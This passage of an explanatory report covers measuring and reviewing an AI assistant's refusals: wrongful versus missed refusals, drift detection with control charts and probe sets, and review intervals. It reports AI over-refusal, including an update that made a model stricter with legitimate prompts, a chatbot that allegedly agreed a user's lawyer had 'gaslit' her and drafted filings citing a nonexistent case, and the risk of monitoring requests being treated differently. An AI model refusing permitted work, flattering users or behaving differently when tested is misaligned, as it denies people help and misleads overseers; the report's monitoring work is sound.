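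Dividing the wrongful refusals by the correct ones separates the assistant's contribution from its users':

(*u* / *c*) × (1 − *q*) / *q*.

The first factor depends on the assistant's behavior, and the second only on what people ask. Here *u* / *c* is about 0.009, so most refusals will be wrongful once fewer than about 0.9% of requests deserve refusal.

The assistant still refuses only 0.77% of legitimate requests, but it used to make one wrongful refusal for every three correct ones and now makes 1.8 for every correct one. The chief pharmacist may have accepted the old ratio but would probably not accept the new one. Staff who find that most refusals are mistaken may also stop taking the correct ones seriously. Patients are in as much danger as before, so the group should write separate rules for pharmacists and leave the patients' rules unchanged.

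The 64% wrongful share depends on several assumptions, including that the pharmacists send about 855,000 requests, four-fifths of the total. That could happen if their dispensing software sent a question with every prescription. If they sent only 200,000, the wrongful share would be about 40%.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the assistant refuses the same share of legitimate requests from both groups. Pharmacists often ask about doses, and their questions closely resemble the ones the assistant is supposed to decline. If it refused 5% of them, wrongful refusals would make up 91% of all refusals. The audit could only place the catch rate between 69% and 94%, but this matters less because the wrongful share stays between 62% and 69% across that range.

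The calculation also depends on reviewers judging refusals by the policy's purpose. The category entry for dose changes lists no permitted users in the patient service, so a reviewer who applied it literally would mark every refusal of a pharmacist's dosing question as correct.

The mix of requests can also shift the other way. During a shortage of a common heart medicine, thousands of patients might ask whether they can halve their tablets. If 10% of 200,000 requests should be refused, the wrongful share of refusals would fall to 7.5%, but missed refusals would rise from 776 to about 2,940. A group that tracked only wrongful refusals would think the assistant had improved.

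### How users respond to a refusal

Refusals can themselves change who uses a service and what they ask, because some users leave and others ask again. For one model, Koala-13b, *RAW* estimated after adjustment that refusals reduced continued use by 3 percentage points, a difference that could have been due to chance. A plain comparison of users who met a refusal with users who got an answer gave 21 points. That figure is misleading because risky questions draw more refusals, and the people who ask them tend to stop sooner whatever the reply.

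The method relies on the randomness in how language models write. The same model may refuse a question in one conversation and answer an almost identical one in another, so which user is refused is mainly a matter of chance. The study took first messages that OpenAI's moderation software gave a risk score above 0.01 and converted each into 1,024 numbers representing its content. It used these numbers and the risk score to predict how likely the model was to refuse and how likely the user was to send another message after the first reply, which was the outcome measured. It then combined the two predictions in an estimate designed to be reliable if either is accurate.

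The data came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public collections of real conversations. They contained 354,127 English conversations with 15 models. Of the 19 combinations of model and collection, 13 had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those 13, a refusal reduced the chance that the user continued by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

GPT-4o appeared twice, losing 7.6 points for a refusal among general users and 2.9 points in a sample weighted towards risky requests. The model version was the same, so at least part of the difference came from the users. A hospital that measured the effect of refusals on patients could not assume the same figure for pharmacists.

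A language model also classified 3,046 messages from people who carried on after a refusal. Of the non-empty messages, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% pressed the model to comply, compared with 6.5% after an answer. Complaints were eight times as common after a refusal as after an answer. Most of the continued use was a second attempt at the same request, so the study presents its estimates of lost users as minimums.

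Rephrasing a refused question and giving up both distort a log. Each rephrasing counts as a new request, so one persistent patient can add three refusals to the month's total, while patients who give up add none. If refusals led a tenth of the patients with legitimate questions to stop using the assistant, the figures would improve, with wrongful refusals falling from 1,500 to 1,350 and their share of all refusals from 25% to 23%.

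The findings may not apply well to a hospital, bank or law firm. Many users in the two collections were enthusiasts and testers, who could abandon a conversation and lose nothing. A patient asking about her tablets still has to decide whether to take them, and the data don't include what users do after they stop typing. Harmless messages score close to zero on the moderation software, so a question about dizziness from such a patient might not have entered the analysis. The study also covers only the effect of the first reply.

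The method also needs answered requests to compare with refused ones, and a deployer with strict rules may have too few. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky requests, so predictably that too few comparable answers remained for a usable estimate. If the medicines assistant declines every question about changing a dose, the hospital will have no answered questions to compare. For categories where refusals vary more, the hospital could try the method on its own log, perhaps with calls to the pharmacy as the outcome. Labelling costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, or $60 for the example month.

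### When professional knowledge changes

In April 2016 the FDA announced new kidney-function limits for metformin, a common medicine for type 2 diabetes. In rare cases metformin can lead to a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and poor kidney function raises the risk. The kidneys clear a waste product called creatinine from the blood, and the old labels ruled out metformin for men with a creatinine level of 1.5 milligrams per decilitre or more and for women with 1.4 or more.

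After reviewing published studies, the FDA concluded that people with mildly reduced kidney function, and some with moderately reduced function, could safely take metformin. It also recommended measuring kidney function by an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, which accounts for age and sex, instead of by creatinine alone. The new labels rule out metformin below a rate of 30 and advise against starting it between 30 and 45.

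Suppose the pharmacists' rules tell the assistant not to suggest a dose for anyone the label excludes, but still list the old label's creatinine limits. A pharmacist asks for the usual starting dose for a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.5. The assistant declines, which would have been right under the old label. The new label uses estimated filtration rate instead, and the man's is about 56, which is high enough to start the drug, so the refusal is now wrongful.

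The copied limits also cause the assistant to answer when it should refuse. A woman of 78 with a creatinine of 1.3 falls below the old limit, so the assistant suggests a starting dose. But her estimated rate is about 42, and the new label advises against starting the drug at that level. After one revision, the same rule causes both a wrongful refusal and a missed one, even though the assistant follows its instructions in both cases.

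A reviewer who checked those replies against the written rule would pass them both. To see that the rule was outdated, she would have to compare it with the current label and know from what date that label applied. The FDA's announcement came first, the manufacturers' new labels followed, and a hospital's own medicines committee might take longer still. The category's owner should record which of these dates reviewers should use.

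Telling the assistant to follow the current label would be safer than copying numbers from it, if the software can look up the label. Even then, the model may have learned the old limits from books and articles written before 2016.

The patients' rule on dose changes would not need to change in this revision, because the assistant can't check a patient's kidney function, whatever the limit is. New evidence can overturn only the rules that contain clinical facts.

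### New laws on what a chatbot may say

A change in the law can also make a policy outdated. In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from providing therapy through AI, although licensed professionals may still use it for supporting tasks. A company whose chatbot gave an anxious patient therapy in July could break the new law if the chatbot gave the same replies in September.

Nevada and Tennessee have also restricted AI in mental-health care. The law firm Dechert compares these three states' laws with a New York bill, S7263, and notes that the bill is unusual in covering many professions.

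According to *Can AI Chatbots Replace Lawyers* (2026), a March summary by the law firm Jackson Lewis, the bill would make a chatbot's "proprietor" liable for substantive responses, information or advice that would amount to practising a profession such as medicine, pharmacy, nursing or law without a licence. The proprietor is whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses the technology to others. The hospital group would therefore be liable for such responses from its medicines assistant, and the company that supplied the model probably would not.

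People could sue for their actual losses, and for legal costs if the breach was wilful. Deployers would have to tell users clearly that they were talking to a chatbot, but this notice would not protect deployers from liability.

S7263 is still a bill. LegiScan's legislative record, *NY S07263* (2025), shows that it reached third reading, the stage before a vote of the full Senate, on 4 March 2026. The Senate amended it on 26 May and sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June, where it remained in early September. A matching Assembly bill reached third reading on 1 June. Unless both houses pass the bill before their session ends at the end of the year, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

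Since the May amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) defines a "covered profession" by reference to the state's licensing laws and expressly names generative AI. Summaries written in March, including one by Jackson Lewis, describe the earlier text, so deployers should check them against the amended version.

As Jackson Lewis describes it, the bill creates liability for a chatbot's answers but not for its refusals. The firm advises deployers to find replies that might count as professional advice and to restrict or redirect sensitive questions. This is sensible for avoiding lawsuits, but a hospital that did it without counting wrongful refusals could refuse harmless questions from many more patients.

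How many more would depend on where courts drew the line. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) accepts that a chatbot that claims to be a lawyer and invents a bar number is dangerous. But it criticises the bill for reaching well beyond impersonation and leaving courts to guess where lawful information ends and unauthorised practice begins. The legal service's own rule lets its assistant explain "full and final settlement" to the tenant but not advise him whether to sign. If he asks what the phrase would mean for his own claim, a court could treat the answer as either information or legal practice.

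### The Nippon Life case

Courts can also change what a chatbot may safely say by applying existing laws to it. The parents of Bowen Wan, the woman with epilepsy, already allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it wrote her tapering schedule (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

The insurer Nippon Life (2026) has made the equivalent claim about law. It sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois on 4 March, accusing the company of practising law without a licence, interfering with a contract and assisting in an abuse of the courts. The contract was a January 2024 settlement with Graciela Dela Torre, who had claimed disability benefits. She gave up all further claims in return for a payment, and the court dismissed her case permanently.

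A year later Dela Torre asked her lawyer about reopening her case, and he told her she couldn't. According to Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, she then allegedly uploaded the lawyer's correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT agreed that he had. She allegedly dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to write a motion to reopen the case, then more than 60 filings in two lawsuits, including a filing that cited a case that didn't exist.

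If that is accurate, her first question would have been hard to catch with a refusal policy. She phrased it as a question about a relationship, but she wanted a second opinion on whether her lawyer was right about a live dispute. That request falls within the legal service's category of advice on a pending case, although the category's examples mention settlements and would not obviously cover a question about feelings. The cost also fell on someone outside the conversation, Nippon Life, which had to pay lawyers to answer the filings.

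OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts words and not a "person". OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT can have the knowledge or intent that the other two claims require. Nippon Life replies that a company is responsible for its product and that OpenAI showed the necessary intent in how it trained the model. Nippon Life also cited OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack in July, which described AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

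Kalish finds OpenAI inconsistent because it praises ChatGPT for widening access to justice while describing it as a word predictor that can't give legal advice. The two positions are easier to reconcile than he allows, since a legal textbook also helps people who can't afford a lawyer without intending anything. But a textbook doesn't read a woman's letters and tell her that her lawyer misled her, and Illinois courts define legal practice broadly, with one definition quoted in the complaint including "all advice to clients".

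The outcome may depend on which statute Nippon Life chose. Illinois has a law from the 1800s that bars unlicensed people from practising law, and another from 1917 that bars corporations from providing legal services. Kalish considers the second the obvious fit, but Nippon Life sued under the first. The judge could reject the claim because of that choice without deciding whether a chatbot's legal advice is lawful.

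The court had not ruled on OpenAI's motion when Kalish wrote on 9 October 2026. A dismissal would not permit a legal service to advise the tenant, because the 1917 law and the rules of other states would still apply. If the case goes ahead, the service would have reason to review how close its permitted answers come to advice.

The suit also shows how an opponent can use a policy change. Nippon Life points to the October 2025 change in OpenAI's usage policies and says the earlier terms did not stop users from seeking legal advice, although OpenAI's head of health AI had said the restriction was not new. A deployer that tightens a rule should therefore keep a record of the old wording and the reason for the change.

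Requests like Dela Torre's are becoming more common. Kalish cites two recent studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers, a share that has grown every year since ChatGPT's release. Detection software can mistake human writing for AI, so the figure is uncertain. But a legal service that wrote its policy in 2023 probably wrote it for users who wanted a term explained, and more of its users may now want a motion drafted.

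### A new line between guidance and financial advice

Legal change can also make a policy too strict. British financial firms used to help customers with pensions and investments in two main ways. They could give general guidance or regulated advice based on the customer's full circumstances. Many people can't afford regulated advice. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates these firms, estimates in *PS25/22* that advice and guidance serve around 23 million consumers poorly.

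The FCA responded with a new regulated activity called targeted support. PwC, an accounting firm, describes it as falling between guidance and full advice. A firm can make a ready-made suggestion to a group of customers with shared needs, without assessing each person. Firms need the FCA's permission to offer it. The FCA made the final rules on 26 February 2026 and took applications from 2 March, and the rules came into force on 6 April.

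If the 58-year-old woman's bank were British, its chatbot would have been right in March to decline to answer her question about moving her pension and offer only the fund's charges and risk rating. From 6 April, a bank with permission could have its chatbot give a prepared suggestion to a group of customers it had defined, such as those nearing retirement whose whole pension was in high-risk shares. If she belonged to that group, a chatbot that still gave her only the charges and risk rating would be following a policy the bank no longer needed.

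The old refusal would still be correct at a bank without permission, so the same reply on the same day could be right at one bank and wrong at another. Even at the first bank, the refusal would be partly correct, because judging whether this fund suits her personally still requires full advice. The right response there is to answer partly, by giving her the group's suggestion and telling her plainly that nobody has looked at her other savings.

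Firms don't have to use the new regime, but Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Rethinking investor engagement* warns that those that don't may have to choose between giving full advice and simply carrying out customers' orders. Freshfields' *FCA finalises targeted support rules applications now open* reports that the FCA planned a further consultation in 2026 on simplifying its investment advice rules. If that moves the boundary again, a bank that rewrote its refusal category in April could soon have to rewrite it.

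## Detecting drift and deciding how often to review

The hospital group's audit covers a single month. To find out whether its results still hold, the group can plot the refusal rate every day, send the assistant a fixed list of test requests before and after each update, and have pharmacists read new samples. Plotting the refusal rate costs almost nothing, while the pharmacists' review costs thousands of dollars. Each check can miss changes that another would catch.

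### A control chart of the refusal rate

A control chart plots a figure over time between two limits, far enough apart that chance alone seldom takes the figure outside them. For a usual rate *p* and *n* requests a day, the customary "three-sigma" limits are

*p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The medicines assistant receives about 6,667 requests a day and refuses 3% of them, so its limits are about 2.4% and 3.6%, or roughly 158 and 242 refusals a day. If nothing changes, the daily count should fall outside these limits only about once a year.

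False alarms will be more common than the formula predicts, because it treats every request as independent. In reality, people rephrase their questions, and what they ask varies with the day of the week. The group should measure how much the rate varied over two or three quiet months and widen the limits to match.

A daily chart is best at detecting large, sudden changes. If a faulty filter doubled the refusal rate to 6%, that day's point would be far above the limit. If an update raised the rate from 3% to 3.3%, adding 600 refusals a month, each day would have only about a 7% chance of crossing the limit, and the group would wait about two weeks on average for a signal. The limits for a month's requests are narrower, at 2.9% and 3.1%, so the monthly rate would be clearly above the upper limit.

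A chart of total refusals cannot show a change in which questions the assistant refuses if the total stays the same. According to the audit, the 200 refusals on a typical day include about 150 correct ones and 50 wrongful ones. Suppose an update makes the assistant answer 50 dosing questions a day that it used to correctly decline, and wrongly refuse 50 questions about labels that it used to answer. The refusal rate stays at 3%, but over a month wrongful refusals double to 3,000 and missed refusals almost triple, from 776 to 2,276.

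A separate chart for each refusal category would reveal that swap, but would miss a swap within a category. Refusal rates can diverge even among closely related subjects. Dai and colleagues saw GPT-4.1's refusals jump for pages on Israel's global image while its rates for related topics stayed fairly stable. Some user groups may also need their own charts. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, makes this point about ethnic groups.

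Small categories need weekly or monthly totals. If the assistant normally refuses 60 requests a month in one category, or two a day, the daily limits are 2 ± 4.2. The lower limit is below zero, so the daily chart could never signal that the assistant had stopped refusing these requests. A day with no refusals happens about once a week anyway. Weekly totals have limits of about 3 and 25, so a week with no refusals would be a signal. Monthly totals have limits of about 37 and 83, which would catch most doublings and halvings. A small law firm's assistant might refuse only 60 requests a month in all, few enough for a lawyer to read every one.

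### A probe set before and after an update

A probe set holds the requests constant, so a change in its results can't come from a change in the users. Suppose the hospital group has 400 test prompts and runs them just before and just after an update, with these results:

| | Refused after | Answered after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused before** | 185 | 5 | 190 |
| **Answered before** | 18 | 192 | 210 |
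| **Total** | 203 | 197 | 400 |

The refusal rate rises from 47.5% to 50.75%. If these were two separate samples of 400 prompts, chance could easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.36). But they are the same prompts, and McNemar's test takes advantage of that by ignoring the 377 whose result did not change. If the update made the assistant neither stricter nor looser, each of the other 23 would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 5 is

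*p* = 2 × [C(23,0) + C(23,1) + … + C(23,5)] / 2²³ = 2 × 44,552 / 8,388,608 = 0.011,

where C(23,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* prompts from 23. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about once in 94 updates, so the group has good reason to think the assistant became stricter.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends this test for checking whether a model has lost accuracy after engineers make it cheaper to run. The paper tests only for losses, which makes the test more sensitive. A hospital has to detect changes in both directions, so it needs the two-sided version used here.

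Their experiments also show why the group shouldn't just count how many results changed. When they ran an unchanged Llama model a second time, its score changed on 1.3% of the questions, and switching hardware or serving software changed up to 2.8%, because of tiny rounding errors. One compressed version of the model changed on 8.7% of questions with no significant loss of accuracy, while another changed on 9.0% and was clearly worse, because more of its answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

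Like the chart, McNemar's test can miss changes that cancel out. If an update caused 20 new refusals and 20 new answers, the test would give *p* = 1, even if all 40 changes were harmful. The group should therefore test the prompts that its policy allows separately from those that the assistant should decline. Suppose 16 of the 18 new refusals and one of the five new answers were on allowed prompts. For those prompts, *p* is 0.0003. For the others, with two new refusals and four new answers, it is 0.69. In this example, the update made the assistant stricter with legitimate questions, with no sign that it got better at declining the prompts it should decline. *RefusalBench* reported the same pattern for Claude Opus 4.7.

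### Random variation and many categories

An AI system can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next with no update in between. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gives an example that doesn't involve refusals. In one set of 18 flawed problems, Claude Opus 5 rejected nine on the first run and eight on a retest. The totals were close, but the model gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of the 18.

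Repeating each prompt reduces this noise. If the assistant refuses a prompt 75% of the time, two single runs will disagree 37.5% of the time. If the group runs the prompt 15 times on each occasion and takes the majority result, the two results will disagree only about 3% of the time. For prompts that the assistant refuses about half the time, the majority result will stay unpredictable however often the group repeats them, so the group should compare the share of refusals instead.

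Some models need more repetition than others. Across several rounds of monitoring, Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 sometimes refused and sometimes answered 5.55% of their pages, compared with 1.99% for GPT-5 and 0.22% for DeepSeek in English. Some of this inconsistency may reflect real changes over time, because the rounds were weeks apart.

Testing many categories separately also causes false alarms. If the group tests 12 categories and treats *p* below 0.05 as a signal, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm even when nothing has changed. Holm's method corrects for this. The group ranks the 12 *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first that is not below its threshold. For any category to count as a signal, the smallest *p*-value must be below 0.0042, which takes at least nine changes in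 that category, all in the same direction. With 400 prompts, each category would have only about 33, so separate tests would detect only large changes.

Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to reach one decision across several sets of questions:

- The pooled test adds up the changes from every set, and works best when an update affects them all.
- The "max drop" test takes the set with the largest change relative to its noise and simulates how large that would be by chance. It works best when only one set has changed.
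- Fisher's method combines the separate *p*-values and falls between the other two.

A signal from any of the three tests flags the model, which can raise the false-alarm rate to as much as three times the nominal 5%. The pooled result doesn't depend on how the group divides its categories, but the other two results do, so the group should settle the categories before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone could redraw them until a signal appeared or vanished.

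### Choosing the prompts and replacing old ones

Prompts near a category's boundary are the most useful for detecting drift because their results are the most likely to change. Kübler and colleagues advise removing questions whose results are unlikely to change, since they make the comparison more expensive without adding information. In one test of about 12,000 questions, the results for almost half never changed in ten deliberately noisy runs. The hospital could start with the "just inside" and "just outside" examples in its category entries. It should also keep the most dangerous requests, even if the assistant has always refused them. A single answer to a request for a schedule to stop an epilepsy drug would matter more than ten changes in questions about vitamins.

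The probe set can't estimate how often patients get a wrongful refusal, because its prompts were deliberately chosen to be awkward. The rise of 3.25 percentage points applies to those prompts, and the same update might barely change the rate among real patients.

A probe set also goes out of date as patients start asking about medicines that didn't exist when the group wrote it, and a revised label can turn a prompt the assistant should decline into one it should answer. If the provider learns the prompts, it could train the model on them or treat monitoring requests differently. The group could keep the list private and replace a tenth of it every three months, running the old and new versions together once at each change to compare results. A pharmacist should also recheck the expected result for every prompt that contains a clinical fact.

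Each result needs a date and a model version. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, criticise developers for publishing undated trust scores and then reusing them for later versions of the model. A hospital would make the same mistake if it repeated last year's probe results in a report on this year's assistant.

### Repeated expert sampling

Expert sampling is the only one of the three checks that measures wrongful and missed refusals among real requests. It can detect a shift in refusals from one kind of request to another within a category, a new kind of user or an outdated rule. However, experts can't read enough requests to detect modest changes.

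The first audit found that 75 of 300 refusals were wrongful. If a second found 90 of 300, the estimated share would rise from 25% to 30%, or 300 more patients wrongly refused a month, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The rise would have to be about seven percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. An increase in missed refusals is even harder to detect. The pharmacists found four in the first 1,000 answers, and a second sample would need at least 13 to show a clear increase. The two audits would probably not detect a doubling from 776 to 1,552 missed refusals a month. The group can get more precise estimates by combining several samples taken under the same software and policy.

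The pharmacists may also become stricter or more lenient over time. To check this, the group can include 50 refusals from the first audit in each later one without identifying them. If the pharmacists call 20 of the 50 wrongful, up from 12 in the first audit, some of the apparent drift comes from a change in their judgment.

Few medical AI products appear to be monitored this systematically. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes current monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive, and cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

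### The case for continuous monitoring

In August 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy research institute, published *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*. Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue that researchers should probe language models continually, for example daily or weekly, instead of relying on one-off audits. One reason they give is that researchers can't go back and check what a model would have said last month.

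The best argument for short review intervals comes from AI Watchman, a system that Metaxa helped to build. It recorded an increase in GPT-5's refusals of pages about abortion. The rate returned to its earlier level about a week later, so a quarterly check would probably have missed the increase.

Metaxa and Engler write about political information, and outside researchers have no record of what a chatbot told its users. The hospital does have a log, so it can review real refusals, but it still can't put a new question to a model version that the provider has withdrawn.

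Metaxa and Engler name cost as the most immediate barrier, partly because their preliminary research suggests repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. At 20 repetitions, one round of the hospital's 400 prompts would take 8,000 requests. A weekly round would add about 35,000 requests a month, or 17% of the assistant's normal traffic. The group could avoid most of these requests by running each prompt once a week and repeating only those whose result changed.

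Some much cheaper checks can show that a model has changed, but not how. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one that sends a model the single letter "x" and records the probabilities it gives to possible first pieces of its reply. Running this check hourly would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The paper also describes a public project that ran a fuller benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Most hospitals could afford that, although it adds up for volunteers.

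Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on one large marketplace return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for a low-cost method that ordinary users could apply. Either kind of check is best used as a signal for the group to run its probe set.

Frequent testing also needs suitable statistics. If the group ran McNemar's test every week and acted whenever *p* was below 0.05, it could expect two or three false alarms a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this with a method that accumulates evidence and lets the tester check it at any time, stopping when it is strong enough.

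### A formula for the review interval

Reading samples is expensive, so the group has to balance the cost of reviewing against the harm from finding a problem late. Suppose that a review costs *C*, that harmful changes arrive at a rate of *r* a month, and that each costs *h* a month until a review finds it. With a review every *T* months, the reviews cost *C*/*T* a month. A harmful change can come at any point between two reviews, so on average it lasts for half the interval. The average monthly cost is therefore

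*C*/*T* + *rhT*/2.

A longer interval reduces the first part and increases the second. Setting the derivative, −*C*/*T*² + *rh*/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

*T* = √(2*C* / (*rh*)).

These figures are only illustrative. Reading 300 refusals twice and 1,000 answers once makes 1,600 readings. At three minutes each, they take 80 hours, or $8,000 if a pharmacist costs $100 an hour. If a harmful change arrives every four months on average (*r* = 0.25) and costs $4,000 a month, the best interval between reviews, *T*, is √(16,000 / 1,000), or four months. If the harm costs $36,000 a month, *T* falls to about 1.3 months.

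The formula comes from reliability engineering, which uses it for equipment that can fail without anyone noticing, such as a standby generator. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Nakagawa's textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, derives the same expression and notes that it has the form of a classic rule for how often a shop should reorder stock. The chapter's machine fails once and then gets a replacement, so the formula is only approximate there. The exact condition, in this report's symbols, is

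e^(*rT*) − (1 + *rT*) = *rC*/*h*,

which gives 3.4 months instead of four. The difference hardly matters, because costs change slowly near the best interval. With harm at $4,000 a month, a review every four months costs $4,000 a month in total, and one every six months costs about $4,330. Waiting a full year would raise the cost to about $6,670.

### Testing the formula's assumptions

The least certain input is *r*. As a rough comparison, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. At that rate, *r* would be about 0.07 a month, and the four-month interval would become 7.5 months. The rates differed widely between providers, from none for OpenAI's services to 2.2 a year for Fireworks, which hosts other developers' models. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The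 researchers couldn't confirm the changes with the providers. Two said they couldn't share details, and two others didn't reply.

This figure could be too high for the hospital, because many changes to a model are harmless. It could also be too low, because it leaves out new model versions, changes to the hospital's own instructions and filters, and changes in users, medicine and law.

The formula also assumes that harmful changes are equally likely at any time, but the risk rises just after an update. *Inspection Policies* shows that inspection frequency should increase in proportion to the square root of the failure rate, so a fourfold rise in risk would justify checking twice as often.

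A third assumption is that every review finds every harmful change, which is unlikely with a sample of only 300. If each review has a probability *d* of finding a change, the average time to discovery rises from *T*/2 to *T*(1/*d* − 1/2). If *d* is one half, the best interval in the first example falls from four months to 2.3. The group might do better to read a larger sample at each review than to hold weak reviews more often.

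Harm may also begin some time after the change that makes it possible. An update could make the assistant willing to write a schedule for stopping an epilepsy drug, but days or weeks might pass before a patient asks for one. Wang's *Delay Time Modelling* describes a branch of maintenance theory built on a similar gap, between the appearance of a defect and the failure it leads to. A check during that gap can prevent all of the harm. The formula ignores this possibility, which is a reason to probe the assistant soon after an update.

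Averages are also a poor guide when the worst outcome is a death. *Inspection Policies* offers another approach for a standby generator, which is to choose the longest interval that keeps the chance of finding it broken in a power cut below a fixed limit. For the hospital, the equivalent is the chance that an undiscovered harmful change is present when a patient asks a question:

1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*).

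With *r* at 0.25 and a review every four months, that chance is 37%. To keep it below 10%, the group would have to review about every 26 days. The cheapest interval may therefore be far too long for the most dangerous categories, even if the hospital has estimated its costs correctly.

### Calendar reviews and triggered reviews

A calendar review takes place whether or not anyone suspects a problem. It can find slow drift in requests, unannounced changes too small to cross a chart's limits, and rules that were wrong from the start. But if the provider updates the model the day after a quarterly review, the change may affect patients for three months before the next one.

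A triggered review can start within days if someone recognises the trigger. It will miss changes that produce no event, such as more carers using the assistant on behalf of elderly parents.

Scheduled and event-triggered reviews work best together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, combines them in a clinical example. Senior clinicians and safety teams review the system's performance weekly or monthly, and also after an incident, a sudden change in performance or a software update. Their evidence includes near-miss reports and clusters of cases in which clinicians overrode the AI.

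Triggers can also allow calendar reviews to be less frequent. If charts and probes quickly found 60% of the harmful changes in the first example, the number left for calendar reviews to find would fall from 0.25 to 0.1 a month. The best interval between reviews would then lengthen from four months to 6.3 months.

However, too many triggers would exhaust the reviewers. Daily charts for 12 categories would together produce about one false alarm a month. A chart signal should therefore start a small check, which leads to a full review only if it finds something.

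### A proposed schedule

No published study appears to have validated a review interval for refusal policies. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025), a proposal for monitoring these models in healthcare, says organisations will have to work out evaluation frequency and error thresholds through experience. Regulators haven't set an interval either, and the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 has no fixed one even for the models it covers.

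The schedule below is therefore a proposal. Its intervals for expert samples are rounded results from the formula, with the same *C* and *r* and assumed harms of $36,000, $4,000 and $500 a month.

| Severity of the worst likely error | Examples | Control chart | Probe set | Expert sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: death, serious injury or loss of a legal claim | Changing a dose; advice on a pending case | Weekly totals | Weekly | Monthly |
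| Medium: a substantial but recoverable loss | Recommending a fund | Weekly totals | Monthly | Every four months |
| Low: inconvenience or a small cost | Label wording; fund charges | Monthly totals | Every three months | Yearly |

The owner should consider both kinds of error when choosing a row. Wrongly refusing even a seemingly minor question, such as how to store insulin, could leave a patient using insulin that heat has spoiled. A firm whose regulator requires an annual test of its procedures should review at least once a year.

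These events would start an extra check in any row:

| Trigger | First response | When |
|---|---|---|
| Update to the model, a filter, the router or the instructions | Run the full probe set, with repeats | Before release if possible, and again within a day of it |
| New user group | Read a separate sample of its refusals and answers | Two weeks after it gains access |
| New law or professional guidance | Compare the category entry with the new text and correct the affected probes | Before the new text takes effect |
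| Serious incident | Read the whole conversation and search the log for similar ones | The same day |
| Chart signal | Look for a logging fault, then read 50 recent refusals and 50 answers from that category | Within two working days |

The hospital can test an update before release only if its provider lets it stay on the old version for a while, so it should ask for that in its contract.

As the group gains experience, it can replace the assumed *r* with its own figure. If it found three harmful changes in two years, it would estimate a rate of 0.125 a month, and at $4,000 of harm a month the formula would give a review every 5.7 months. But with only three cases, the 95% interval for the rate is so wide that the best time between reviews could be anywhere from about three months to a year. The estimate also leaves out any harmful changes the reviews missed, so the group should be slow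 to use it as a reason to review less often.

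## Carrying out a review and changing a category

Under the schedule, the hospital group's pharmacists read a sample of dose-change refusals every month. One month they find enough wrongful refusals that the chief pharmacist, who is responsible for the category, calls a review.

### The evidence and the people

The category accounts for 4,500 of the month's 6,000 refusals. The pharmacists read 300 of them and judge 60 wrongful, or 20%, which suggests about 900 wrongful refusals in the category for the month (95% interval: about 710 to 1,120). Forty-two of the 60 were responses to questions about a single missed dose, such as "I forgot this morning's tablet. Should I take it now?" The assistant declines these because the category covers requests to say what dose a particular person should take. But the leaflet in the box usually gives everyone the same answer, and repeating it doesn't alter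 anyone's treatment. Six other missed-dose refusals were correct, because the patients had gone several days without their tablets or took a medicine that is dangerous to restart without advice.

The chief pharmacist also brings evidence of the opposite error, missed refusals. The pharmacists found 20 in a sample of 500 answers that mentioned changing or stopping a medicine. Eight of the 20 came late in a conversation, after the assistant had declined once and the patient had asked again.

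The group received only three complaints about the category, all from people the assistant had refused. If the engineer uses the method from *RAW* to estimate how refusals affect patients who don't complain, the calculation should include the date, in case conditions change while the data are being collected. In the study's largest samples, the overall refusal rate tripled during collection, though adjusting for the date changed the estimated effects by at most 0.13 percentage points.

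Four people attend the review, which the chief pharmacist chairs. A lawyer explains which refusals the law or the provider's terms require, which may be fewer than a cautious manager assumes. An engineer traces errors to the model, a filter or the instructions. A member of the hospital's patient council can point out, for instance, that nobody answers the pharmacy's phone on Sundays.

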